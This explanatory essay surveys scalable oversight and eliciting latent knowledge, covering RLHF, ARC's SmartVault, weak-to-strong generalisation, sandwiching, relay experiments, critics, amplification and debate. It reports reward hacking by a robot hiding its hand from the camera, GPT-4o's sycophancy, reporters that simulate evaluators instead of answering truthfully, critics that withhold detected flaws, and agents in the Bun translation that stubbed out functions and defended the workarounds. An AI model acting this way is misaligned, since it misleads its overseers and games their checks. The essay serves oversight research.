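# Can AI assistance or more time let human evaluators match what a model knows?

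## What is the gap between what a model knows and what an evaluator can judge?

AI developers use human ratings to help train models and to help decide whether they are fit for release. Both uses assume that the *evaluator*, the person (or the model standing in for one) whose judgments train or test the AI, can tell a good output from a bad one. That assumption becomes less reliable as models grow more capable, because a model may have information that the evaluator lacks, or may work out more from the same information. Ratings then reflect how good an output looked to the evaluator, which can differ from how good it was.

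This difficulty has led to two research problems. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of judging well the outputs of models more capable than the evaluator. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the evaluator cannot observe it.

### How a rating becomes a training signal

Much of present practice descends from the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and training makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. A programmer normally writes the reward as a formula. It is unclear how to write one for a task such as scrambling an egg, but people can recognise success when they see it, so the team derived the reward from human choices instead.

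The procedure runs as a loop. The program acts, at first more or less at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns scores that account for the person's choices, and the program trains to raise its predicted score. The link between scores and choices is

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

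where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. Equal totals mean an even chance. A lead of two points for clip 1 means that the person should prefer it about 88% of the time. The predictor saves a great deal of labour: according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour of a person's time against about 70 hours of simulated practice.

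The reward predictor fits the person's choices, which are its only information about the task. The 2017 team allowed for human error by assuming that one choice in ten was random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic ones don't. If a certain kind of bad clip regularly looks good to people, a predictor that fits the data correctly will give such clips a high score, and training will push the program towards producing them.

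In early experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. OpenAI dealt with this case by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluator to judge.

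Chatbots are trained in a similar way, with more sources of reward, and have similar problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes combined to cause this, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

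The GPT-4o case is milder than the robot case in one respect, because a careful reader can recognise flattery in the text. The robot's trick was invisible from the camera's position, so even careful study of the picture might not have exposed it.

### Latent for whom?

A fact is *latent* for someone who cannot observe it directly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that, in this field, the fact is latent for whoever is asking the questions. The model may observe the fact or may only infer it.

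Their example of the second possibility is a drone that streams data from a camera and a laser range-finder to a human operator, so that the operator and the drone receive the same data. The operator can't interpret the range-finder's output, which is a cloud of points, so the drone's AI may have much better guesses about the size and distance of nearby objects. Giving the operator more raw data would do little to help. In both situations, developers can't directly reward correct answers in training about things they can't check.

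*Latent knowledge*, then, is what a model uses in its predictions or actions but its evaluator cannot observe.

### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrated the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond and many sensors and machines for stopping burglars. Its owner can't operate the machinery, so an AI does. The AI's core is a *predictor*, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the AI took those actions. People rate these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video should rate highly.

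Many of the sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the video. Some keep the diamond safe, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. If the videos look alike, the sequences get the same rating, and the ratings don't steer the search toward those that keep the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but don't want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated sequence might defeat any given set of sensors, and they think the situation is already dangerous if the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

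We say the predictor *knows* about the tampering because it has to account for the tampering to predict the video. If a plan has a thief fix a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and then take the stone, the video from then on depends on the picture and no longer on the pedestal. To forecast those frames correctly, the predictor has to work out somewhere in its computation that the lens is covered.

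Across many plans, a model that notices the theft and the picture would predict better than a cruder predictor that notices neither. The cruder predictor would also forecast a diamond for this plan and be right by luck, but it would be wrong for some plans in which the picture slips or the thief forgets it. This is close to one of the informal criteria in the report's appendix, which is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact reliably and the model predicts better because it does.

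If the predictor contains the information, the owner could try asking for it. ARC's design adds a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which uses what the predictor has computed about the situation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the owner discards the plan without needing to understand how the tampering would have worked.

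A wrong answer from the reporter is not always a sign that the model is holding something back. Christiano and colleagues set three conditions for saying that a model gave a bad answer despite knowing better:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean, including words such as "diamond" and "still in the room".
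- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question has to concern something concrete that a person can easily understand, and the case has to be a central one. A missing diamond with a fake in its place qualifies. An AI that builds a strawberry from scratch raises a real doubt about whether the result counts as a strawberry, so an answer either way would not.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. This is most likely when the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event did not occur.

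The last condition uses the word that needs explaining, as the report acknowledges. It offers no formal definition of knowledge and leaves people to judge each case. That seems acceptable for the vault, where few people would dispute the judgment, but it would be less so for a messy real model.

Friedl and colleagues later supplied a definition that relies on some simplifying assumptions. They represent the model's beliefs as probabilities over a set of variables. They call an answer *honest* if it names the value that the model considers most probable given what it observes, and *truthful* if it names the actual value. If a weather model believes it is raining and answers that it is, the answer is honest even if it is not raining. Eliciting latent knowledge aims at honesty in this sense, so the most an evaluator can hope to recover is the model's best guess. The definition also assumes that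 people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which a real model might not do.

### Two reporters with the same record

The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently. ARC imagines a vault operated by an AI weak enough that people can follow everything it does, including its occasional clumsy attempts at tampering. Developers train the reporter on these cases and hope that it still answers honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

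A *direct translator* is a reporter that answers from what the predictor has worked out. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's location and looks up which human description covers it.

A *human simulator* works out what the evaluator would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer, whether or not it is true.

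In an easy case, the diamond is gone and a weak AI has tampered with the camera so crudely that anyone watching can tell. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers no because it is not there, and the human simulator answers no because a person would have noticed. In a hard case, a much stronger AI replaces the diamond with a fake that nobody could detect on the video. The direct translator still answers no, but the human simulator answers yes, so an owner who relies on the simulator again rewards plans that fool people.

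On the easy cases, the two reporters give identical answers, so they get identical scores in training. If the people who label the cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake. But Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find. By their deliberately strict standard, a method fails if they can describe one plausible case in which it goes wrong. The vault example is therefore evidence that the failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the failure would occur.

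The same problem arises in more ordinary work. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would approve, and the difference will appear only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. They call the second kind of model an *evaluation simulator*, since the evaluator need not be human. They prove that training on behaviour alone cannot rule out such a model with certainty if the training method does not favour one equally capable model over another.

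### Augmenting the evaluator

One response is to augment the evaluator. Here, *augmentation* means anything that lets evaluators correctly label cases they otherwise couldn't, such as more time, better tools, inside information or help from an AI. This differs from data augmentation in machine learning, which means adding altered copies of existing examples to a training set, such as a flipped photograph of a cat that keeps the label "cat". The white lines in the robot's scene were a small example of augmenting the evaluator. ARC's report considers several larger ones, including help from AI assistants, and finds a counterexample to each.

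An example with invented figures may help distinguish the two senses. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings from the vault and the unaided owner can label 700 of them reliably. Adding mirror-image copies of those 700 gives 1,400 training examples, but none shows tampering that the owner would have missed. Now suppose an assistant helps the owner label another 150 recordings correctly. This adds far fewer examples, but if the owner alone would have mislabeled some of those 150, a reporter that simulates the unaided owner will give answers that conflict with the labels. Even with the assistant, the owner still cannot label the remaining 150 recordings reliably.

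Scalable oversight research largely looks for ways to augment human evaluators that keep working as models improve. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the goal as reliable supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) focuses on how to get a reliable reward signal for training when human supervision is scarce, limited or less capable than the system it supervises.

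It is impossible to tell whether assistance helped evaluators if nobody can check their answers. Bowman and colleagues get around this problem with sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Experimenters pick a task at which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without the experts', and the experts mark the results at the end. A test with a hidden answer key can take the experts' place.

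Such experiments yield an unassisted score, an assisted score and a ceiling, the score that true labels or expert supervision would give. A standard way to combine them is the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (assisted − unassisted) / (ceiling − unassisted)

If people score 60% alone and 75% with help, and the ceiling is 90%, the method recovered half the gap, a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means the help made no difference, 1 means it did as well as true labels, and a negative value means it made the score worse.

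The measure comes from a slightly different experiment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) used a small model as the evaluator. A large model trained on the small model's imperfect labels was compared with the small model itself and with a large model trained on true labels. On common language benchmarks, the largest models often recovered more than 50% of the gap between those two. In the least favourable setting, predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers, the figure was roughly 10%.

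The ratio should be reported with the raw scores, because a gain of five points is half the gap if the ceiling is ten points up but only an eighth if it is forty points up. The ratio is also meaningless when there is no gap to recover. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a comparison in which the weaker model scored 0.894 on a test of common-sense reasoning and the supposed ceiling was 0.891. Calculating the ratio also requires true labels, which by definition are missing for outputs that nobody can judge.

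### Two questions that are easy to run together

The same formula can measure different things, depending on what the "assisted" score is. If the score is how often a person with an AI assistant picks the right answer, the result shows how well that person can judge the output with that help. If the score is a model's performance after training on imperfect labels, the result describes the model's behavior, in particular on cases where its evaluator was wrong or could not judge.

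Most experiments test the evaluator without training the model being evaluated, because this takes fewer resources. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), for example, compares methods by how accurately a weaker model judges with a stronger one's help. It does not train the stronger model on those judgments, and explicitly uses their accuracy as a proxy for how useful they would be in training.

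How well an evaluator can judge cases doesn't settle whether training will produce an honest reporter. An evaluator might label every training case in the vault correctly and still end up with a human simulator, since it would fit those labels as perfectly as a direct translator. An evaluator who can label only easy cases might, with luck, get a direct translator, which would answer well on recordings that no person could judge. Augmentation improves the evaluator's judgments directly, but it affects the model's behaviour on cases the evaluator still can't judge only through the labels it adds. Those labels help only if they rule out the bad reporters, and a reporter that simulates the evaluator *with* the assistance would fit them just as well as an honest one.

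## How far does more time take a human evaluator?

The simplest way to help an evaluator is to give them more time. They can use it to check more considerations of a kind they already understand, such as every date and sum in a 200-page contract, or to learn concepts they lack, such as enough contract law to see that one of the clauses is void. The gain from checking is fairly predictable, since twice the hours cover about twice the pages. Learning may take years, and it is much slower if there is no one to teach the concepts because nobody has worked them out yet. More time doesn't help if the evidence is missing, as when the robot's hand hid the object from the camera.

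### Reading for longer and knowing more

A reading test called *QuALITY* (2021) comes close to measuring the first use on its own. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words. The researchers recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They screened them with a shorter passage and ten multiple-choice questions, two of which were deliberately ambiguous, to see whether people would notice. Of the 148 workers who completed the screening, 45 passed. The researchers invited all 45 both to answer questions with no time limit and to answer questions with only 45 seconds to skim or search the passage.

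With no time limit, people answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, but under the limit they could answer only about half. Reading 4,000 words at 250 words a minute takes about 16 minutes, and readers under the limit had around a twentieth of that. The questions were also meant to resist skimming, which makes the difference larger than it would be for questions picked at random. Still, both groups came from the same screened pool and the text contained everything they needed, so time accounts for most of the difference.

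Rein and colleagues (2023) tested people on material that is much harder to learn. Their dataset, *GPQA*, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other experts, who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the same field as the question, answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Non-experts, who were highly trained in other fields, scored 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

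Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The non-experts beat guessing by 9 points and the experts beat it by 40. With half an hour and a search engine, then, the non-experts got less than a quarter of the way from guessing to expert performance. The gap between the two groups is partly due to the design, because the researchers paid writers more for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. They also didn't vary the time, so we can't tell from the result how well non-experts would have done with a day or a week per question. Enough time does work eventually, since the experts were once non-experts, but they needed years of study.

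Models have since passed both groups. The best GPT-4 baseline in the 2023 paper scored 39%. In November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts mostly got right and most non-experts got wrong. Because of that selection, the human percentages above don't apply to the subset. A non-expert grading such a model would have to spot its occasional errors in a field where their own answers, even after research, are little better than guesses. But the non-experts in GPQA had to find the answers themselves, and checking a worked solution may be easier than producing one. Sandwiching experiments test this directly.

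### Dividing the time among many people

If half an hour is too little for one person, many people working half an hour each might be enough. The research organisation Ought studied this idea under the name *factored cognition*. It asked whether people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into self-contained pieces, each solvable by someone who doesn't know the rest. Ought was motivated partly by iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on this kind of teamwork.

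In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants each. In most sessions, participants split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person had 90 seconds to answer a piece of the problem or break it into further questions for others. Ought (2018) found that questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, so the groups finished only a few. Participants became frantic under the 90-second limit, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write. It still expected the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more total time.

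A second experiment dropped the requirement to break the problem up. Programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and working code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then handed the notes and the program to someone new. According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), one programmer working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay programmers spent about 48 hours on 40 puzzles, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and solved four.

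That comparison makes solo work look somewhat better than it is. The players' hours were spread unevenly, some of the players could not have solved these puzzles alone, and nobody ran a proper control group. But reports from inside the relay suggest that catching up on earlier work can use up a shift. One player sometimes spent the full ten minutes reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts. If understanding the state of a problem takes *c* minutes and a shift lasts *s* minutes, each person has *s* − *c* minutes left to make progress. Once *c* reaches *s*, adding more people produces no more progress, however many hours they contribute in total.

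The longest chain had 41 players working ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total. A mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end, because finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes. A given player made the most progress when an earlier one had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

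Ought's later experiment is closer to what an evaluator does, and it limited what each person could see instead of how long they had. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert then added quotations against each step of the argument. Each judge saw only one step, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

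Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When they saw the full arguments, people's combined judgments were correct on 34 of the 49 claims, or 69%. The evaluators collectively accepted only one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the rule for combining the judgments after seeing the data, and two other rules it tried on the same judgments were 59% and 55% accurate. I would therefore treat 69% as optimistic.

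Many of the errors occurred because judges lacked the context of the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, but a judge who saw only those quotations couldn't tell. The facts that would have corrected the judge were scattered across the review, so no short quotation could convey them, but anyone who read the whole review would have seen them.

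### What it would cost to read everything

Evaluators' time is also expensive, and AI has left them less of it for each piece of work they have to check. This is clearest in software, because companies record who reviewed what. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a colleague traditionally reviews before they join the main code.

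By April 2026 developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

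A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure attention exactly. Developers also did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not visibly collapse. He and his colleagues consider such measures coarse because they miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had generous AI budgets and a public target, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

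*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and had AI agents translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at a time. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is describing his employer's product.

Suppose a reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, carefully enough to find faults, for six hours a day. This speed is an assumption, so the table also includes a slower and a faster one.

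| Lines per hour | Hours to read 535,496 lines | Six-hour days for one person | People needed to finish in 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,677 | 446 | 41 |
| 400 | 1,339 | 223 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 535 | 89 | 9 |

At the middle speed, one person would need about a working year. That estimate is low, because checking a translation means reading both versions, and the Rust code had reached about 780,000 lines by the time Sumner wrote his account. Reading both would take some 3,290 hours, or about two and a half years. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and it would have taken 195 people, each reading 400 lines an hour, to keep pace.

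Sumner estimates that writing the translation by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Reading all the original code once would thus have taken around a third as much labour as writing the translation by hand. That was a tolerable addition when people wrote the code, but AI cut the writing to 11 days without shortening the reading.

Sumner relied mainly on tests and other agents instead. Bun's existing test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a third language, so it could run unchanged on the new version. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change in a fresh session, with instructions to look only for reasons the code was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original, but he spent much of his time watching the process. At one point, agents assigned to fix compilation errors began replacing the faulty functions with empty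 stand-ins and writing long comments to defend their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

The translated program passed every test before Sumner merged it, but users and developers have since found 19 faults that the translation introduced, all now fixed. In one case, a line in the Zig version registered a file and checked the result. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust removes that type of check from the finished program, along with anything inside it, so the file was no longer registered. A reviewer who knew this rule might have noticed the problem in seconds, while one who didn't could have compared the two lines for hours without seeing it.

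The conditions for this substitution were also unusually good, because the old program defined the right behaviour and years of tests described it in detail. An evaluator judging a new research plan or strategic advice has no comparable program or tests to run.

### Spending the time on fewer cases

More time can help an evaluator even if they don't read everything. One person reading 400 lines an hour for six hours a day could read about 5% of Bun's original code in 11 days. If they chose the passages at random, they would get a fair estimate of how common ordinary mistakes were.

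Rare faults are harder to find by sampling. If one change in 1,000 contains a serious fault, a perfect reviewer who examines 100 random changes has about a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, they would have to examine about 3,000. Sampling is therefore better for measuring a model's usual quality than for catching rare, serious faults.

A small number of judgments can shape how a model handles many other cases, because the model generalises from them in training. The simulated robot that learned a backflip needed only around 900 judgments. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between careful labels on a few cases and quick labels on many. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with language models that classified answers as right or wrong. They priced true labels at $1 each and unreliable labels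 from a much smaller model at 10 cents each. The model trained on the unreliable labels first, then on the true ones.

Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only good ones worked best from $1,024 upwards. Between those budgets, a mixture did better than either. If a careful label took 30 minutes and a quick one took three, the same pattern would favour quick labels alone up to 32 hours of work, and careful labels alone from 512 hours.

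These thresholds depend on the task and the model, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The finding that larger models needed fewer good labels may be more lasting. On a broad exam-style test, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what a model with 8 billion parameters knew, but they brought out most of what one with 70 billion knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten. Mallen and Belrose call the trend weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's training service may have helped GPT-4o-mini in ways they couldn't see. If the trend holds, spending time on a few careful labels becomes more worthwhile as models improve.

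However, the experiment assumes that money can buy a true label. Giving evaluators more time comes close to producing true labels for questions like those in QuALITY, but half an hour helps a non-expert very little on GPQA. The cheap labels also came from a small model, whose mistakes may differ from those of a hurried person.

It also matters which cases get the careful labels. Mallen and Belrose tried giving them to the examples on which the model was least certain after training on cheap labels. At a budget of about $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the random variation between runs, and it did not help at larger budgets. The rule can also miss mistakes that hurried evaluators make consistently, because a model trained on their labels may repeat those mistakes with confidence, and those cases would then never reach the careful evaluator.

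## How do critics, decomposition and debate enlarge what a human can check?

With more time, an evaluator can read everything once or study a sample carefully. An assistant that can locate a fault could instead point the evaluator to it. Researchers have proposed several ways to train AI models to do this. The case for all of them is that judging work is often easier than producing it, and that assistants can improve along with the models they help to judge.

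Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can mean trying an enormous number of routes, but anyone can check a finished route by ticking off the towns. Research is a looser example, since a good paper takes expertise and hard work to write, but peer reviewers routinely assess one in much less time. Evaluation may be no easier when the answer is a bare yes or no, because checking it may mean answering the question oneself. Leike and colleagues think it becomes easier again if the model must also explain its answer.

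Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it. Someone who could not have found the bug may still be able to tell whether a critic is right about it, so they can train the critic. The critic can also keep up as models improve, because developers can build it from the model it criticises. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to do both jobs, and expected any information it had about mistakes in its answers to be available when it criticised them. Extra time lacks this advantage, because the amount a person can read in an hour doesn't increase as models improve.

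Larger models in the 2022 study were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, but Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. They also expect some tasks to be hard to evaluate this way. For example, judging a plan for solving climate change may require answering difficult economic questions, and those may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, so the task never breaks down into easier questions.

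To compare the methods, suppose a town council asks an AI model whether its flood wall would hold back the worst flood in a century, which would reach 3.8 metres. The model writes a 250-page report of about 100,000 words and concludes that the wall would hold. Its calculation depends on a statement on page 171 that the wall beside the school is 4.2 metres high, but the correct height, given in the surveyor's table on page 240, is 3.2 metres. At 250 words a minute, a council officer would need six hours and 40 minutes to read the report once, and would catch the mistake only if they still remembered the figure 69 pages later.

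### Critics that point to flaws

A critic receives a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. Saunders and colleagues worked mainly with summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, an answer placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game setting. The passage ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so a reader who had missed them could confirm the critique in seconds.

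Their model learned to write critiques by imitating ones people had written. It also learned to predict whether people would call a critique valid and helpful, so it could write several and keep the one that scored highest on this prediction.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) also used rewards in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, reviews code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, then rated several critiques of the altered code side by side. A reward model (another name for a reward predictor) learned from these comparisons, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques with higher predicted ratings.

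The raters know of at least one fault in each program because it was inserted deliberately. Without that knowledge, a rater may struggle to confirm an obscure comment and may not notice what a critique has left out. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

CriticGPT quotes passages from a program and comments on each, making about four comments per program in the standard setting. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called /safedir, and it checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT commented that a similarly named folder would get past the check. Someone who would never have thought of this can easily confirm it, because a path beginning with /safedir2 also begins with /safedir.

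Longer critiques mention more real faults but also more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues control this by generating 28 samples for each program and picking the critique with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. With the flood report, the critic would be more likely to comment on page 171, but the officer would have more false alarms to check.

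The method assumes that a critic that detects the conflicting heights will also describe the conflict. Saunders and colleagues found signs that a model can detect flaws without describing them. They had a model write two answers and compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's own verdict on whether an answer had flaws, and the other used its critiques, which people marked for validity and severity. On the summaries, choosing by verdict gave better results, and the difference did not shrink in larger models.

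The models therefore seemed to detect problems that their critiques left out. Part of the difference may be less worrying, because a model might recognise a careless contributor's writing style and mark the answer down without having found a particular flaw. These models had also learned to criticise only by imitation. But to the officer, a critic that doesn't mention page 171 looks the same as one that has read a sound report.

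### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, have the human build an answer instead of judging a finished one. In their method, *iterated amplification*, training repeats a loop:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard for them and asks the model a series of easier ones. A separate copy of the model answers each.
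2. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains to predict that final answer directly from the original question. Researchers call this step distillation.

The improved model then assists the person in the next round, so the person can take on slightly harder questions. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a person H working with copies of a model X. X is trained to imitate Amplifyᴴ(X), which gets better whenever X does. This version uses no reward, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it *imitative amplification*. A second model learns to imitate the person's part and generates most of the training data, so the person has less work to do.

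In one test task, the model must work out where an item ends up when 64 items are shuffled by the same fixed rule up to 63 times. The supervisor can look up only the effect of a single shuffle. With two look-ups, the supervisor can answer a question about two shuffles, and the model learns to answer such questions directly. For four shuffles, the supervisor asks the model where the item is after two, and then where an item in that position would be after two more. Once the model has learned to answer questions about four shuffles, the supervisor can use the same method for eight.

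In all five test tasks, a short program stood in for the human supervisor. The model learned the shuffling task from about 7,000 queries to this program, whereas learning such tasks from correct answers alone took tens of millions of examples. Demonstrations of how to split a problem can therefore replace a much larger number of solutions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether people can split real problems.

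They assume that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, because the model trains on the better results and the next round starts from there. Ought's relay programmers were slowed by having to catch up on earlier work, but that delay matters less here because the teamwork only produces training data, and the finished model answers without it.

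Ought's other problem, missing context, remains. If the officer asks whether each chapter of the flood report contains a mistake, every copy can honestly answer no, because neither page 171 nor page 240 looks wrong on its own. The officer can find the mistake without seeing the whole report if they think to ask which measurements the conclusion depends on, and then whether each one matches the survey.

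Small errors can also grow from round to round. Suppose the model answers questions about two shuffles correctly 99% of the time. An answer about four shuffles depends on two of those answers both being right, so it is correct about 98% of the time. If the model learned to repeat every round's mistakes, its answers about 32 shuffles would be correct only about 85% of the time. The model in the experiment learned all five tasks, so errors don't have to build up like this, but its supervisor followed a reliable method every time.

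If the loop went on indefinitely and the model learned perfectly, it would give the answers that a person would give with access to that same model. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, calls this ideal *HCH*. It consists of a person who can put questions to perfect simulations of themselves, each of whom can do the same. If everyone asked four questions and the chain stopped ten levels below the first person, about 1.4 million people, all but the first simulated, would contribute to one answer.

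In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano wrote that he considered HCH the best precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment" at the time, though a problematic one. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, objected that the definition may not single out one system, because HCH is any set of answers that stays the same when a person with access to it answers the questions. If a slogan were so persuasive that anyone who received it as an answer would repeat it, a system that always returned the slogan would fit the definition. Limiting the number of levels removes this ambiguity, because the people at the bottom have nobody to consult.

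### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which a person only rates the result, as in ordinary chatbot training, but has AI assistants to help. The first agent, A₁, learns a narrow task, such as checking figures, from ratings that people can give unaided. A₁ then helps people rate A₂ on a harder task, A₂ helps them rate A₃, and so on. At each stage, a reward model trained on these ratings supplies the new agent's reward.

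Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take a great deal of time, so AI assistants summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the grammar. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they can also rate the assistants' work.

For the flood report, the officer would read short accounts from assistants that had checked things such as the calculations and the sources, and would then rate the report. The quality of the rating depends on the list of checks. If no assistant compares the measurements with the survey, the writing model would not be penalised for wrong measurements, and training may favour those that make the rest of the report look better. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list of checks and another could look for omissions.

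They compare the scheme to a proof by induction. If people can align A₁ with their intentions, and each aligned agent is enough help to align the next, then every agent in the series is aligned. The comparison holds only if mistakes at one stage do not cause larger ones at the next, which they leave as an open question. This question matters more as the series gets longer, because people do a smaller share of the evaluation themselves.

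### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents debate a question before a human judge. Each agent states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss.

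"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but can weigh each one after hearing it.

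The debate leaves out Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers because it follows a single line of argument, and an agent that switches to another loses. This keeps the debate short. A strong opponent will attack the weakest point it can find, so if that point survives, the judge has some reason to trust the others. Irving and his colleagues compare debate to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play and see who wins.

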